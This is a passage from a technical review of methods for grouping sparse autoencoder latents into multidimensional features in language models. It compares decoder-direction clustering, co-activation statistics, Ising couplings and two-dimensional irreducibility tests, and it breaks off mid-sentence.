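One cause is that clusters are connected groups, so two latents can belong to the same cluster without being similar if a chain of links connects them. If each latent has a cosine of 0.6 with the one before it and otherwise points in a new direction, the first and fourth have a cosine of 0.22, and the first and sixth only 0.08. A cluster could drift this way from weekdays to times of day to meals. Some of the Mistral clusters have hundreds of latents, which is large enough for such drift.

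Engels and colleagues suggest hierarchical clustering with single linkage as a possible improvement. This method starts with each latent in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups that contain the most similar pair. It records the groups that form at every threshold, so a ring that stays connected only at a threshold of 0.3 would appear among the results. But it would not prevent the drift, since one similar pair is still enough to merge two groups.

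#### Several latents for one direction

Several latents in an SAE sometimes have nearly the same decoder direction but fire in different contexts. Zhang and Wang (2026) call this feature sharding in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, for example, they found one latent that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessives such as "whose". The two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74. In their sample, the latents fired 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together.

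Despite these different contexts, the two latents affect the model in much the same way. Zhang and Wang added each direction to activations in which neither latent was firing. Both directions raised the model's score for the same test word by similar amounts, and the overall changes in the model's output had a cosine similarity of 0.94. The pair therefore looks like one direction that the SAE has split by context.

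The Mistral algorithm would link such a pair if they were among each other's nearest neighbours. Because the latents rarely fire together, the cloud would consist mostly of two rays 42 degrees apart. It would span a plane but be a mixture of two one-dimensional pieces rather than an irreducible feature. A larger family of near-copies would form a fan of rays, which is easier to mistake for a continuous shape.

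Zhang and Wang found that pairs of latents with closely aligned decoder directions differ in where they fire. In about 22% of these pairs, the two latents fired in largely separate places, while in about 15%, one latent fired mostly where the other did. They also counted latents as redundant if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. In the median SAE, the quarter of latents that contributed most to the total activation had 1.64 times as many redundant partners per latent as the average active latent. False merges of this kind should therefore be most common among the latents that matter most for reconstruction.

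#### A fixed number of clusters

Spectral clustering assigns every latent to a cluster. The GPT-2 SAE has 25,000 latents, which very likely represent more than 1,000 unrelated features. If so, at least one of the 1,000 clusters must contain latents for more than one of these features, and most clusters probably do. A ring of seven latents is far smaller than the average cluster of 25, so it may share its cluster with a dozen or more latents for other features.

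Other latents in the cluster make the ring harder to see. The next stage of the search keeps every token on which any latent in the cluster fires, so the first few principal components may describe those other latents instead of the ring. The weekday, month and year circles were still visible, but weaker or less familiar ones might not have been. An algorithm that has to produce 1,000 groups may also split a large feature across several of them.

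#### Directions shared across the dictionary

Latents for unrelated features can also share a component. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this. It looked for pairs of words with the same relationship. If a model represented "capital of" as a fixed direction, the step from "Austria" to "Vienna" would be parallel to the step from "Switzerland" to "Bern". An initial search among the decoder directions of SAEs for Gemma-2-2b found mostly noise.

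To find out why, Li and colleagues examined the model's activations at layer 0 for word pairs with known relationships. The largest component of the differences between paired words mainly reflected the difference in word length. Since "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three names, this component distorted the expected shape. They removed such components with linear discriminant analysis, which favours directions that separate known groups over directions along which members of the same group differ. The pairs then formed much tighter groups.

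The same problem could affect clusters of latents. Suppose two decoder directions each have a quarter of their squared length along a word-length direction, and the remaining parts of the two vectors have a cosine of 0.35. By the same formula as for the cones, the full cosine is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51, which is high enough to link them. A shared component helps the clustering if it belongs to the feature and otherwise harms it, and the cosine alone doesn't show which. Linear discriminant analysis can't easily fix this, because it requires the groups to be specified in advance.

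It is unclear how often this happens. The word-length result concerns activations in the earliest layer, whereas the published circles come from decoder directions in layers 7 and 8. Li and colleagues also found that the decoder directions of Gemma-2-2b are spread unevenly. A few principal components account for more of the variance than they would in a random cloud. The variance of successive components fell with a slope of −0.47 in layer 12, twice as steep as in layers 0 and 24.

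This unevenness alone, though, has little effect on the threshold. If the steeper slope held across all 2,304 dimensions of the model, the typical cosine between two random latents would rise only from about 0.02 to 0.03. Global directions are a problem mainly for latents with an unusually large share of their length along one such direction.

### What the angle between decoder directions reveals

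These errors raise the more basic question of whether the angle between two decoder directions is evidence that the latents belong to one feature. Bhalla and colleagues argue that the angle carries "no privileged information" about this. When an SAE captures a feature, the latents that span it may be nearly perpendicular, and when it tiles a feature, latents for adjacent regions need not point in similar directions. In their view, latents belong together because of when they fire.

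The angle between decoder directions is probably meaningful, since the days in the weekday circle follow calendar order. If a model arranged its features only to limit their overlap, any set of nearly perpendicular directions would work equally well, and which features were neighbours would be accidental.

Li and colleagues provide broader evidence from an SAE with about 16,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. They clustered the latents once by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions and once by how often they fired in the same 256-token passage. The two sets of clusters agreed more than expected by chance, by 954 standard deviations. One large region was most active on code and mathematics.

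That figure shows that the agreement is real but gives little indication of its strength. The comparison is also coarse, because latents that fire in the same passage often share only a topic. Li and colleagues describe the agreement as holding for clusters at a coarse enough scale. A method that can separate code from English prose may still fail to separate weekdays from months.

Zhang and Wang use the cosine similarity of two latents' decoder directions to measure redundancy, meaning that the latents represent the same concept. They defend this choice by distinguishing the encoder, which determines when a latent fires, from the decoder, which determines what it adds to the activation. If two latents had the same encoder direction and fired together with equal strength, the SAE could replace them with one and reduce its sparsity penalty. But the usual training loss doesn't directly penalise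 two latents for having the same decoder direction, so this kind of redundancy can survive training.

They also checked whether latents with similar decoder directions have similar meanings. A language model wrote a short explanation of each latent from the texts on which it fired most strongly, and a second model turned the explanations into vectors. Across about 95,000 pairs of latents from 136 SAEs, the similarity of the explanations rose with the cosine similarity of the decoder directions. The rank correlation was 0.42, and it was positive in 130 of the 136 SAEs.

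With a correlation of 0.42, the cosine is a useful guide to meaning, but many pairs do not follow the trend. More importantly, measuring redundancy only requires that latents with similar directions tend to have similar meanings, while searching for multidimensional features also requires that latents for the same feature have similar directions. Latents for Monday and Thursday belong to the same feature, but their directions need not be close. Similarity of meaning is also not enough, since two words can be related without being values of one multidimensional feature.

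Whether latents that tile the same feature have similar decoder directions depends mainly on how many of them fire together. If only one latent fires at each point of a circle, its decoder direction has to point towards the values it reconstructs. Adjacent values lie in similar directions, so adjacent latents must too, provided there are enough of them. Engels and colleagues have this case in mind, and here the claim that tiling latents need not point in similar directions is too strong. When several latents fire together, only their sum has to match the feature, so their individual directions are much less constrained, and the angle between two of them is weaker evidence of whether they represent the same feature.

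The second situation is probably closer to the SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama-3.1-8B, which had 64, 128 or 256 active latents. In those SAEs, a feature's latents overlap and each one represents only part of the value, as with the separate latents for a year's decade and last digit. Their direct test of decoder cosine is limited, however, because it used only the top three latents for each of three features (colours, days and temperature). The cosine did not separate the features, while measures based on joint firing did. But three latents spread evenly around a ring of days would be 120 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.5, even if the SAE's full set of weekday latents formed an unbroken chain of close neighbours. The test shows that the angle between distant pieces of a feature is uninformative, but the algorithm for Mistral relies on the angle between adjacent pieces,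 and testing that would require all the latents for each feature.

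## Grouping latents by how often they fire together

Researchers can also group latents by co-activation, or how often they fire together, regardless of where their decoder directions point. This can link latents that clustering by cosine similarity would separate, such as four latents that represent a circle along two perpendicular axes. If each latent fires whenever the point lies on its side of the circle, it shares half of its firings with each of its two neighbours. Unrelated rare latents would share far fewer by chance, so grouping by co-activation can join all four.

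Grouping latents by co-activation can also separate those that point in similar directions but rarely fire together. Zhang and Wang found one such pair, with one latent for "the" and the other for possessives like "whose".

Weekdays are harder to group this way because a token can't be both Monday and Tuesday. If each day has its own latent, the seven latents never fire together, so a method that groups latents by joint firing puts them in seven different groups.

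### Measures of joint firing

Let pᵢ be the firing rate of latent i, and pᵢⱼ the share of tokens on which latents i and j both fire. If the two latents are unrelated, pᵢⱼ is close to pᵢpⱼ.

Jaccard overlap takes the tokens on which at least one of the latents fires and gives the share on which both do:

Jaccard = pᵢⱼ / (pᵢ + pⱼ − pᵢⱼ)

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no records of firing. It is 0 for unrelated latents and 1 for latents that always fire together:

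φ = (pᵢⱼ − pᵢpⱼ) / √[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

Conditional co-activation is the probability that one latent fires when the other does. It has two values for each pair, depending on which latent comes first:

P(j | i) = pᵢⱼ / pᵢ and P(i | j) = pᵢⱼ / pⱼ

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the rate of joint firing with the rate expected by chance. A PMI of 3 bits means that the latents fire together eight times as often as unrelated latents would:

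PMI = log₂ [pᵢⱼ / (pᵢpⱼ)]

Pearson correlation has the same form as φ but uses the strengths zᵢ and zⱼ, with zeros for tokens on which a latent is inactive. This can make related latents look less related than they do under φ. On the four-latent circle, if the circle is rare and its points are evenly spread, φ between neighbours is about 0.5, but the Pearson correlation is only 0.32 because one latent's strength falls as the other's rises.

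Li and colleagues compared φ and Jaccard overlap with three other measures. The Dice score, 2pᵢⱼ/(pᵢ + pⱼ), ranks pairs in the same order as Jaccard overlap. The overlap coefficient divides pᵢⱼ by the smaller of the two firing rates, so it equals the larger of the two conditional probabilities. The simple matching coefficient also counts tokens where neither latent fires, which makes it nearly useless for rare latents. For example, two unrelated latents that fire on 0.1% and 1% of tokens score 0.989.

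### How firing rates limit the scores

If latent j fires more often than latent i, j must sometimes fire without i, which limits how high some of the scores can go. If their firing rates are pᵢ and pⱼ, Jaccard overlap can't exceed pᵢ/pⱼ, and φ can't exceed √[pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) / (pⱼ(1 − pᵢ))]. For rates of 0.1% and 1%, these limits are 0.1 and about 0.31, even if the rarer latent never fires alone. The table compares such a pair with four others.

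| Firing rates and relationship | Jaccard | φ | Larger conditional probability | PMI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 1%, rarer latent never fires alone | 0.10 | 0.31 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% each, together half the time | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.0 |
| 0.1% each, never together | 0 | −0.001 | 0 | −∞ |
| 0.1% each, unrelated | 0.0005 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 25% each, unrelated | 0.14 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

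The pair in the top row could be a latent for numbers in general and a latent for years. They fire together as often as their firing rates allow, yet their Jaccard overlap is lower than that of the unrelated latents in the bottom row. Rates as high as 25% do occur. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) trained one SAE in which 512 of the 2,048 latents fire on each token, so the average latent fires on a quarter of tokens.

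Dense latents, which fire on most tokens, are one source of false positives. If a latent fires on 90% of tokens, it fires alongside any unrelated latent about 90% of the time that latent is active. A search based on conditional co-activation could therefore link it to the whole dictionary, merging groups that have nothing else in common. φ and PMI avoid this problem because φ subtracts the joint firing expected by chance and PMI divides by it.

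PMI has the opposite weakness. Suppose two latents each fire 10 times in a sample of 10 million tokens, and they fire together once by chance. Their PMI is 16.6 bits, far above the 6.6 bits of the closely related pair in the table. This is unlikely for any given pair, but 5,000 latents this rare form about 12.5 million pairs, and around 125 of those pairs would fire together once by chance. A search that uses PMI therefore needs to require a minimum number of joint firings, which excludes the rarest features.

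Even latents that belong together can have few joint firings in a sample. Suppose two latents each fire on one token in 100,000 and share a fifth of their firings. A sample of 10 million tokens contains about 20 joint firings, which is enough to detect the link, since we would expect only 0.001 by chance. If each latent instead fires on one token in a million, with the same overlap, the sample contains about two joint firings, and there is roughly a 13% chance that it contains none.

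### Latents that exclude one another

Latents that tile a feature don't fire together, and this exclusion is the evidence that they belong together. But when latents are rare, those that exclude each other look almost the same as unrelated ones. In the table, φ is −0.001 for two latents that never fire together and 0 for two unrelated ones. Detecting the difference requires a sample large enough for unrelated latents to fire together several times by chance. The next table shows what to expect from 10 million tokens.

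| Firing rate of each latent | Firings of each latent | Joint firings expected if unrelated | Chance of no joint firings if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 0.001 | 99.9% |

Two latents that each fire on one token in 10,000 would fire together by chance about ten times in a billion tokens, which is more than three times as many tokens as the GPT-2 SAEs saw in training. When latents fire less often than that, it is almost impossible to tell from their firing alone that they exclude each other.

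A larger sample would not be enough, because latents for different features are also often mutually exclusive. A latent for "Monday" never fires on the same token as a latent for "banana" if each responds only to its own word. The search needs another reason to group the "Monday" latent with the "Tuesday" latent rather than with the "banana" latent.

Tiling is less of a problem for a continuous feature if its latents cover overlapping regions. Neighbouring latents then fire together on the values they share, and a chain of positive links can connect the whole feature. Weekday names don't have this overlap because no tokens represent values between one day and the next. Co-activation may therefore be best at finding continuous features, whereas clustering by direction seems to do well with cycles that take a few common values.

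### Ising couplings

Bhalla and colleagues try to make use of both joint firing and exclusion by fitting an Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets. They set sᵢ to +1 if latent i fires on a token and to −1 if it is silent, and give each pattern of firing the probability

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ )

The first sum runs over all pairs of latents and the second over single latents. hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between i and j. If every other latent stays the same, the odds that i fires are e^(4Jᵢⱼ) times as high when j fires as when j does not. A positive coupling means the two latents tend to fire together, and a negative coupling means they tend not to.

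For a dictionary of only two latents, the coupling has a simple formula:

J = ¼ ln [ p(both fire) × p(neither fires) / ( p(only i fires) × p(only j fires) ) ]

Firing rates don't limit this number the way they limit Jaccard overlap. It is 1.9 for the latents in the earlier table that fire together half the time, and it has no upper bound for the pair in which the rarer latent never fires alone. In practice, a penalty on large couplings keeps the estimates finite.

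In a larger dictionary, the model can also separate direct links from indirect ones. Suppose one latent fires on legal terms and another on formal phrasing, and both fire more often in court judgments. Their φ is positive even if they have no other connection. If a third latent fires on court judgments and fully explains the link, the coupling between the first two is zero. If no latent represents the shared context, its effect appears in the fitted model as a direct link between the two.

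#### Why a general latent helps

Conditioning on other latents could also help with the weekdays. Suppose each day's latent fires on one token in 10,000, and a general weekday latent fires on all seven days. In 10 million tokens, the general latent fires 7,000 times and each day's latent 1,000 times. If we ignore the general latent, we would expect Monday and Tuesday to fire together only 0.1 times by chance, so the absence of joint firings means little. But if each fired independently on a seventh of the weekday tokens, we would expect about 143 joint firings, so their absence is strong evidence of a negative coupling. There is no such evidence for Monday and "banana", which don't share a general latent.

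However, sparsity can stop the general latent from firing on those tokens. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). For example, the SAE can add the direction for "starts with S" to the latent for "short" and leave the general "starts with S" latent silent on that word. It then fires one latent instead of two and reconstructs the activation equally well.

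An experiment with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents demonstrated absorption. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent for each. When feature 1 occurred only if feature 0 did, absorption appeared in the latents for those two features.

If absorption is complete, the latents for features 0 and 1 never fire together, even though feature 1 never occurs without feature 0. But their decoder directions become more similar, because the latent for feature 1 now points equally along both features. Its cosine similarity with the latent for feature 0 is 0.71. Comparing decoder directions can therefore reveal a relationship that can't be seen from co-activation.

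#### Fitting and grouping

Fitting the Ising model exactly would require a sum over all 2⁵¹² possible firing patterns of the 512 latents. Bhalla and colleagues therefore maximise the pseudo-likelihood, which uses only the probability that each latent fires given the state of all the others. They choose the strength of the penalty on couplings using a criterion that balances fit against the number of nonzero couplings.

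They then ignore the signs of the couplings and apply Louvain community detection, an algorithm that looks for groups with unusually strong links inside them. Because the signs are ignored, a group can contain latents that fire together, latents that exclude each other, or a mixture of the two. The average sign within a group then indicates how the SAE represents the feature. A small group with mostly positive couplings suggests subspace capture, a large group with mostly negative couplings suggests tiling, and a mixture of signs suggests dilution.

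The last step checks that a few principal components account for most of the variation in the latents' strengths, and that each later component accounts for much less. This removes groups that have no simple shape, but it also favours features with few dimensions. A real feature whose variation spreads evenly over ten dimensions would show no sharp drop after the second or third component.

In theory, the model's coupling between two latents is zero exactly when they are independent given the other latents. The proof assumes that every pattern of firing is possible. The SAEs for the artificial data break this assumption because exactly k latents always fire, though the effect is probably small. If a random 8 of 512 latents fired on each input, the correlation between any two would be about −0.002.

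Dilution, which Bhalla and colleagues found in current SAEs, is a bigger problem. They expect well-defined groups from capture and tiling, but not from dilution, where positive and negative couplings mix. They therefore call post-hoc grouping "a workaround, not a solution".

A larger dictionary has many more couplings to fit. They describe the fitting for the SAEs with 512 latents, which have about 131,000 possible couplings. They ran the full search on a Llama SAE with 32,768 latents and about 537 million possible couplings, but they don't explain how they scaled the method. This SAE has 64 latents firing at a time, so its average latent fires on about 0.2% of tokens. Two unrelated latents at this rate would fire together about 38 times in 10 million tokens, but many of the latents that matter for rare features fire far less often.

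The artificial data were easier than text in two ways. No shape was rare, and the researchers chose the shapes in each example at random, so no two unrelated shapes regularly appeared together. The clean groups they found show that couplings can recover known shapes, but the experiment did not test how well the method works with rare features or shared topics.

The search on Llama did return groups for temperature, colours and political bias, three properties whose shapes the researchers already knew. So the method can work on a language model despite these difficulties, at least for familiar features.

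### The comparison of five measures

Bhalla and colleagues also compared Ising couplings with four other measures: decoder cosine similarity, conditional co-activation, Pearson correlation and PMI. They used the small test from the previous section, which has three latents each for colours, days and temperature. A good measure should give high scores to the nine pairs whose latents belong to the same feature and low scores to the other 27.

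Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the three features most clearly, while cosine similarity and Pearson correlation did not separate them clearly. The paper draws no conclusion about PMI. There are 280 ways to divide nine latents into three groups of three, so a clean separation is unlikely to be luck. But nine latents are far too few to rank the measures reliably or to estimate their error rates across a whole dictionary.

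Three latents for one feature can point in very different directions, which puts cosine similarity at a disadvantage. The selection procedure makes such differences more likely. It picks latents one at a time by how much of the feature's remaining variation their decoder directions explain, and removes each chosen direction before picking the next, so it tends to skip a latent that points almost the same way as an earlier choice.

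Conditional co-activation did well, which suggests that the chosen latents often fired together, as expected under dilution. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about cleanly tiled features, for which conditional co-activation would be zero. It also provides little evidence about features with a common topic. Colours, days and temperatures usually appear in different contexts, but days and months share many contexts and would be harder to separate.

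Conditional co-activation performed about as well as the Ising model in this test, and it is much easier to compute for a large dictionary because it needs only counts of firings. Fitting the Ising model's couplings should help mainly when latents exclude one another or when a third latent explains why two others fire together, but the comparison did not isolate either case.

### Latents that share a topic

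Related latents may fire in the same text without representing the same feature. Latents for ingredients, quantities and cooking times may all fire in a recipe, but they don't form one multidimensional feature. How easily a search groups such latents by mistake depends partly on whether it counts joint firings on single tokens or over longer passages.

Li and colleagues took up to four blocks of 256 tokens from each of 50,000 documents and ignored activation strengths of 1 or less. Counting how often latents fire in the same block, rather than on the same token, largely solves the problem of small counts. A latent that fires at random on one token in 10,000 appears in about 2.5% of blocks. In 200,000 blocks, two unrelated latents of this kind would occur together about 128 times, compared with 0.5 times on the same token.

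Blocks also reduce the problem of exclusion, since a passage that mentions Monday often mentions Tuesday. But they make shared topics much harder to distinguish from shared features. Latents for "Monday", "meeting" and "office" could be grouped together because the words appear in the same emails.

Li and colleagues found that the clusters follow topics. With two clusters, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English cluster split into one part for short messages and dialogue and another for long scientific papers. The code and mathematics cluster appeared with all five co-occurrence measures.

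Of the five, φ agreed best with the positions of the latents' decoder directions. To test this further, the researchers trained a classifier to predict a latent's φ-based cluster from its decoder direction alone. It beat a classifier trained on random directions by 74 standard deviations. But with three clusters, each contains more than 5,000 latents on average, far too many to isolate a weekday ring.

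#### Families of topics and subtopics

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found much smaller groups, with a median of five to seven latents. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues trained SAEs on embeddings of scientific abstracts, about 272,000 from astrophysics and 153,000 from computer science. An embedding is a single vector that represents a whole text, so two latents count as firing together if they both fire on the same abstract.

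The grouping procedure measured the link between two latents by dividing the number of abstracts on which both fired by the number on which one of them fired. It dropped links below 0.1, kept the strongest set of remaining links that connected the latents without forming loops, and pointed each link from the more frequent latent to the rarer one. This produced "feature families", each with a general parent and several more specific children. Repeating the process without the parents produced smaller families. The procedure used only latents whose firing a language model could predict well from a short description, so it excluded structures that are hard to put into words.

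Latents in the same family fired together 1.8 to 8.4 times as often as latents in different families, depending on the SAE. But when the researchers weighted joint firings by strength, the ratio was about 1 in two of the three computer science SAEs, so the families showed almost no grouping by that measure.

Children often fired with their parent but less often with one another. In astrophysics, a parent and child fired together about 7 to 12 times as often as two children did. In computer science, the ratio was only 1.2 to 3.5. The astrophysics pattern resembles the weekday example, in which a general latent connects specific latents that never fire together.

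O'Neill and colleagues tested whether these families were multidimensional features by rebuilding the embeddings from one family at a time and plotting the principal components, as Engels and colleagues had done for their clusters. They found no irreducible structures. Abstracts that activated only one latent in the family formed straight lines in the plots, as expected from a mixture of one-dimensional features. A topic with several subtopics can therefore produce a clear group in the co-activation data without being a multidimensional feature.

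O'Neill and colleagues also reordered the decoder matrix of the same SAEs in two ways that would make any groups appear as blocks, but found no comparable groups in the decoder directions. One of the methods came from Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, who had used it to find two clusters in their own SAE. About a quarter of that SAE's latents lay mostly in a subspace with a quarter of the dimensions, and these latents tended to fire on a narrow range of tokens.

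The absence of blocks doesn't rule out smaller structures. Even the two clusters found with this method are thousands of times too coarse to reveal a ring of seven latents in a large dictionary. Embeddings of whole abstracts may be organised differently from a language model's activations on single tokens. The study shows that co-activation can reveal groups that a broad search of the decoder matrix misses, but not the kind needed to find multidimensional features.

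### Combining direction and joint firing

The two approaches make different mistakes, so a natural idea is to combine them. The simplest rule scores each pair of latents by the larger of its cosine similarity and its Jaccard overlap. The table applies this rule to examples from this section and the previous one. For the circles, the scores are for neighbouring latents.

| Latents | Cosine similarity | Jaccard overlap | Larger of the two |
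|---|---|---|---|
| Circle with seven latents, one fires at a time | 0.62 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Circle with five latents, one fires at a time | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Circle with four latents on perpendicular axes | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| General latent and a specific one that absorbed it | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Latents for "the" and "whose" | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.74 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the rule gives the same result as cosine similarity alone in all five cases. It finds the circle with seven latents, misses the other two circles, and still links "the" with "whose". A threshold of 0.3 would find both missed circles, but it would also add many more links based on direction. In Mistral, a low enough threshold merged all the latents into one cluster.

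Part of the problem is that the two scores are on different scales. A cosine similarity of 0.3 is modest for two latents in the same feature, while a Jaccard overlap of 0.3 is high for latents with different firing rates and impossible for some pairs. A separate threshold for each score would be better. For example, a search could link two latents if their cosine similarity is at least 0.5 or their Jaccard overlap is at least 0.2, which would find the four-latent circle without linking latents whose directions are only weakly similar.

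Taking the larger score, or accepting a link that passes either threshold, would not remove any false links, however, because it can only add to the links from either measure alone. If direction links two unrelated features and joint firing links one of them to a third, all three end up in the same cluster. Requiring a high score on both measures would remove many of these false links, including the one between "the" and "whose", but it would also break up every circle in the table.

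Decoder direction and joint firing are not independent evidence either. Li and colleagues found that latents with more similar decoder directions also tend to have a higher φ over 256-token blocks, and that this pattern is clearer in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b than in layer 0. When both measures link two latents, both links may only reflect that the latents fire in the same kind of text.

Rare features are still hard to find with any such combination. Suppose a circle is active on one token in a million and the SAE has somehow given it four perpendicular latents. In 10 million tokens, each latent fires about five times and shares two or three of those firings with each neighbour. Because the latents are perpendicular, their directions don't link them, and a minimum number of shared firings high enough to exclude chance coincidences elsewhere in the dictionary could easily exclude these too.

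## Scoring clusters with two-dimensional tests

Clustering the GPT-2 SAE left Engels and colleagues with 1,000 groups of latents, and they looked at plots of only about half of them. To score every group without relying on a person's eye, they computed the separability and mixture indices for each cluster and ranked the clusters by

score = separability index × (1 − mixture index)

A cluster ranks high when its points neither split into independent parts nor concentrate in one band. The three known circles all ranked in the top 28, so the ranking is informative. But the search measures both properties on two-dimensional point clouds, while most clusters have more than two dimensions. The scores also depend on how many points a cluster has and which tokens the search keeps.

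### How the indices are computed

For a flat cloud f, the separability index is

S(f) = min over θ of I(a; b)

where a and b are the two coordinates of the cloud after a rotation by the angle θ. Engels and colleagues first shift and scale the cloud so that its mean is zero and its average variance along the two axes is one. They clip it to a square with sides of length 6 and divide the square into a grid of 40 by 40 cells. The share of points in each cell serves as the probability p(a, b) in the formula for mutual information. They repeat this for 1,000 angles and keep the lowest value.

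The score in bits depends on the grid. A perfectly thin circle has infinite mutual information, but on this grid it scores about 2.4 bits. *On the Theory and Algorithm for rigorous discretization* (2014) proves that doubling the number of divisions raises the estimated mutual information for any set of samples. The paper adds that this is harmless if only the ranking matters and the estimates keep their true order.

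The grid also uses the same scale for both axes. If a ring is five times as long as it is wide, its short side spans only about five cells, and much of the dependence between the coordinates disappears. The index therefore favours rings that are close to round.

The mixture index is

M(f) = max over v and c of P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

The unit vector v sets the tilt of a straight band and the number c sets its position. The band extends on each side of its centre line by ε times the typical (root mean square) distance of the points from that line. Engels and colleagues used ε = 0.1 for their ranking. A band near the edge of the cloud is wider than one through the middle because the points lie further from it on average. On a perfect circle, a band through the centre contains 4.5% of the points, while a band along the edge can contain up to 22%, the most of any band.

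The test uses gradient descent to look for the best band, adjusting v and c in small steps that increase the share of points inside. A point is either in the band or out of it, which leaves gradient descent no slope to follow, so the test replaces the sharp boundary with a gradual one and sharpens it over 10,000 steps. The search can still end with a band that is good but not the best. This error always lowers the mixture index, making a mixture look more like an irreducible feature.

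Engels and colleagues checked both indices on four artificial clouds:

| Their reading of the cloud | Share of points in the best band | Separability index (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 63.96% | 0.37 |
| Irreducible | 17.84% | 2.68 |
| Separable | 7.94% | 0.12 |
| Separable, and probably also a mixture | 25.90% | 0.25 |

The mixture and the irreducible feature are easy to tell apart here, but an earlier version of the paper used a mixture with only 36.21% of its points in the band. Scores that are interpreted differently can also be close together. Engels and colleagues read 25.90% as a likely mixture and 17.84% as an unlikely one, and a perfect circle scores between the two, at 22%.

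### Features with more than two dimensions

The definition of irreducibility applies in any number of dimensions, but the computation is hard to extend beyond two. A rotation in ten dimensions has 45 angles, compared with one in two dimensions, and a grid with 40 divisions along each axis would have about 10¹⁶ cells. Engels and colleagues therefore project each GPT-2 cluster onto the planes of principal components 1-2, 2-3, 3-4 and 4-5. They compute both indices in each plane and average the results. A cluster with fewer than five latents has fewer planes.

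Two-dimensional tests work badly for a feature that spreads evenly over many dimensions. Suppose a feature's points are spread uniformly over the surface of a sphere in k dimensions. The feature is irreducible whenever k is at least two. However we split its coordinates into two groups, the length of one group fixes the length of the other, so the groups are never independent. The feature is also not a mixture, because no flat slice contains a positive share of the points.

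The two-dimensional test compares only one pair of coordinates at a time. On a sphere of radius one, the joint density of two coordinates x and y is proportional to (1 − x² − y²)^((k−4)/2), and the density of x alone is proportional to (1 − x²)^((k−3)/2). Putting these into the formula for mutual information gives exactly log₂(2e/π), or 0.79 bits, in three dimensions. The value then falls quickly:

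| Dimensions of the sphere | Mutual information between two coordinates (bits) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.01 |

For points spread evenly over a sphere in ten dimensions, two coordinates account for only a fifth of the squared length on average, so neither constrains the other much. The index is lower than the 0.12 bits of the artificial cloud that Engels and colleagues called separable. Scoring more planes would not help, because projecting the sphere onto any plane through its centre gives the same distribution of points.

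Some features with many dimensions avoid this problem. Suppose a feature represents an angle θ by the four numbers cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ and sin 2θ. It occupies four dimensions, but its points form a closed curve, and plotting any two of these coordinates gives a circle, a parabola or some other thin curve. The separability index is high in every plane. The test is therefore biased mainly against features with several independent degrees of freedom, such as those whose points form a surface or a solid.

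It is uncertain how many features this affects. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) presents an autoencoder whose latents can each cover several dimensions. In layer 18 of the language model Qwen 3.5, five dimensions capture most of its "composite" latents well, but a long tail has more complicated shapes. Its "quadratic" latents consistently have high rank, meaning they use many dimensions, so the answer depends partly on how the autoencoder is built. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) uses the same clustering step to find subspaces, but ignores clusters of three or fewer latents because three dimensions are probably too few to hold the relevant information. This cutoff is based on judgement rather than measurement, and the two-dimensional tests are based on the opposite judgement.

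The clusters themselves also extend beyond the planes that the search scores. Dalili and Mahdavi clustered the decoder directions of the same two SAEs and counted how many principal components it took to account for 80% of the variation in each cluster with more than three latents. The median cluster had 2.18 times as many latents as components in GPT-2 and 1.67 times as many in Mistral 7B. At the GPT-2 ratio, an average cluster of 25 latents would need eleven or twelve components, and the test uses five. (They measured the directions and not the reconstructed activations, which may be concentrated in fewer dimensions.)

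Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, advises against assuming that the later components are only noise in a note in the company's *Circuits Updates* (2024). A model may need to keep nearby values of a feature further apart than the simplest shape would allow, and it can do so by bending that shape into extra dimensions. The early components would then give a clean plot, and what looks like noise in the later ones would be part of the feature.

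#### What averaging does to a ring

Averaging over planes also lowers the score of a feature that occupies only one of them. Suppose a cluster has a perfect ring in components 2 and 3, while components 1, 4 and 5 vary independently of the ring and each other. The separability index is 2.4 bits in the ring's plane and zero in the other three planes, so the average is 0.6 bits. If the independent components are normally distributed, the average mixture index is about 0.19, and the cluster scores 0.49. If two latents could reconstruct the same ring, a cluster of just those two would have a single plane and score 1.9.

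A ring could also fall outside the four planes. Five components form ten pairs, and the test skips six of them, such as components 2 and 4. A uniform circle varies equally along both axes, so its two components tend to be adjacent in the order. An uneven ring, such as one for years in a corpus that mostly mentions recent ones, may vary much more along one axis than the other, so an unrelated component can come between its two components.

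The published circles score somewhat better than this example because they are cones. A point's position along component 1 limits its distance from the cone's axis, so components 1 and 2 are also dependent, which raises the average.

### Rare clusters and small samples

Independent coordinates look dependent when few points fall on a fine grid. With 100 points and 1,600 cells, most points are alone in their cell, and many are alone in their row or column. In such a sample, knowing a point's column often identifies its row, even if the coordinates are independent.

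Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015), in *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*, explain this bias in the context of recordings from neurons. Their formula for the average error, applied to a grid with r rows and c columns, all in use, and N points, is

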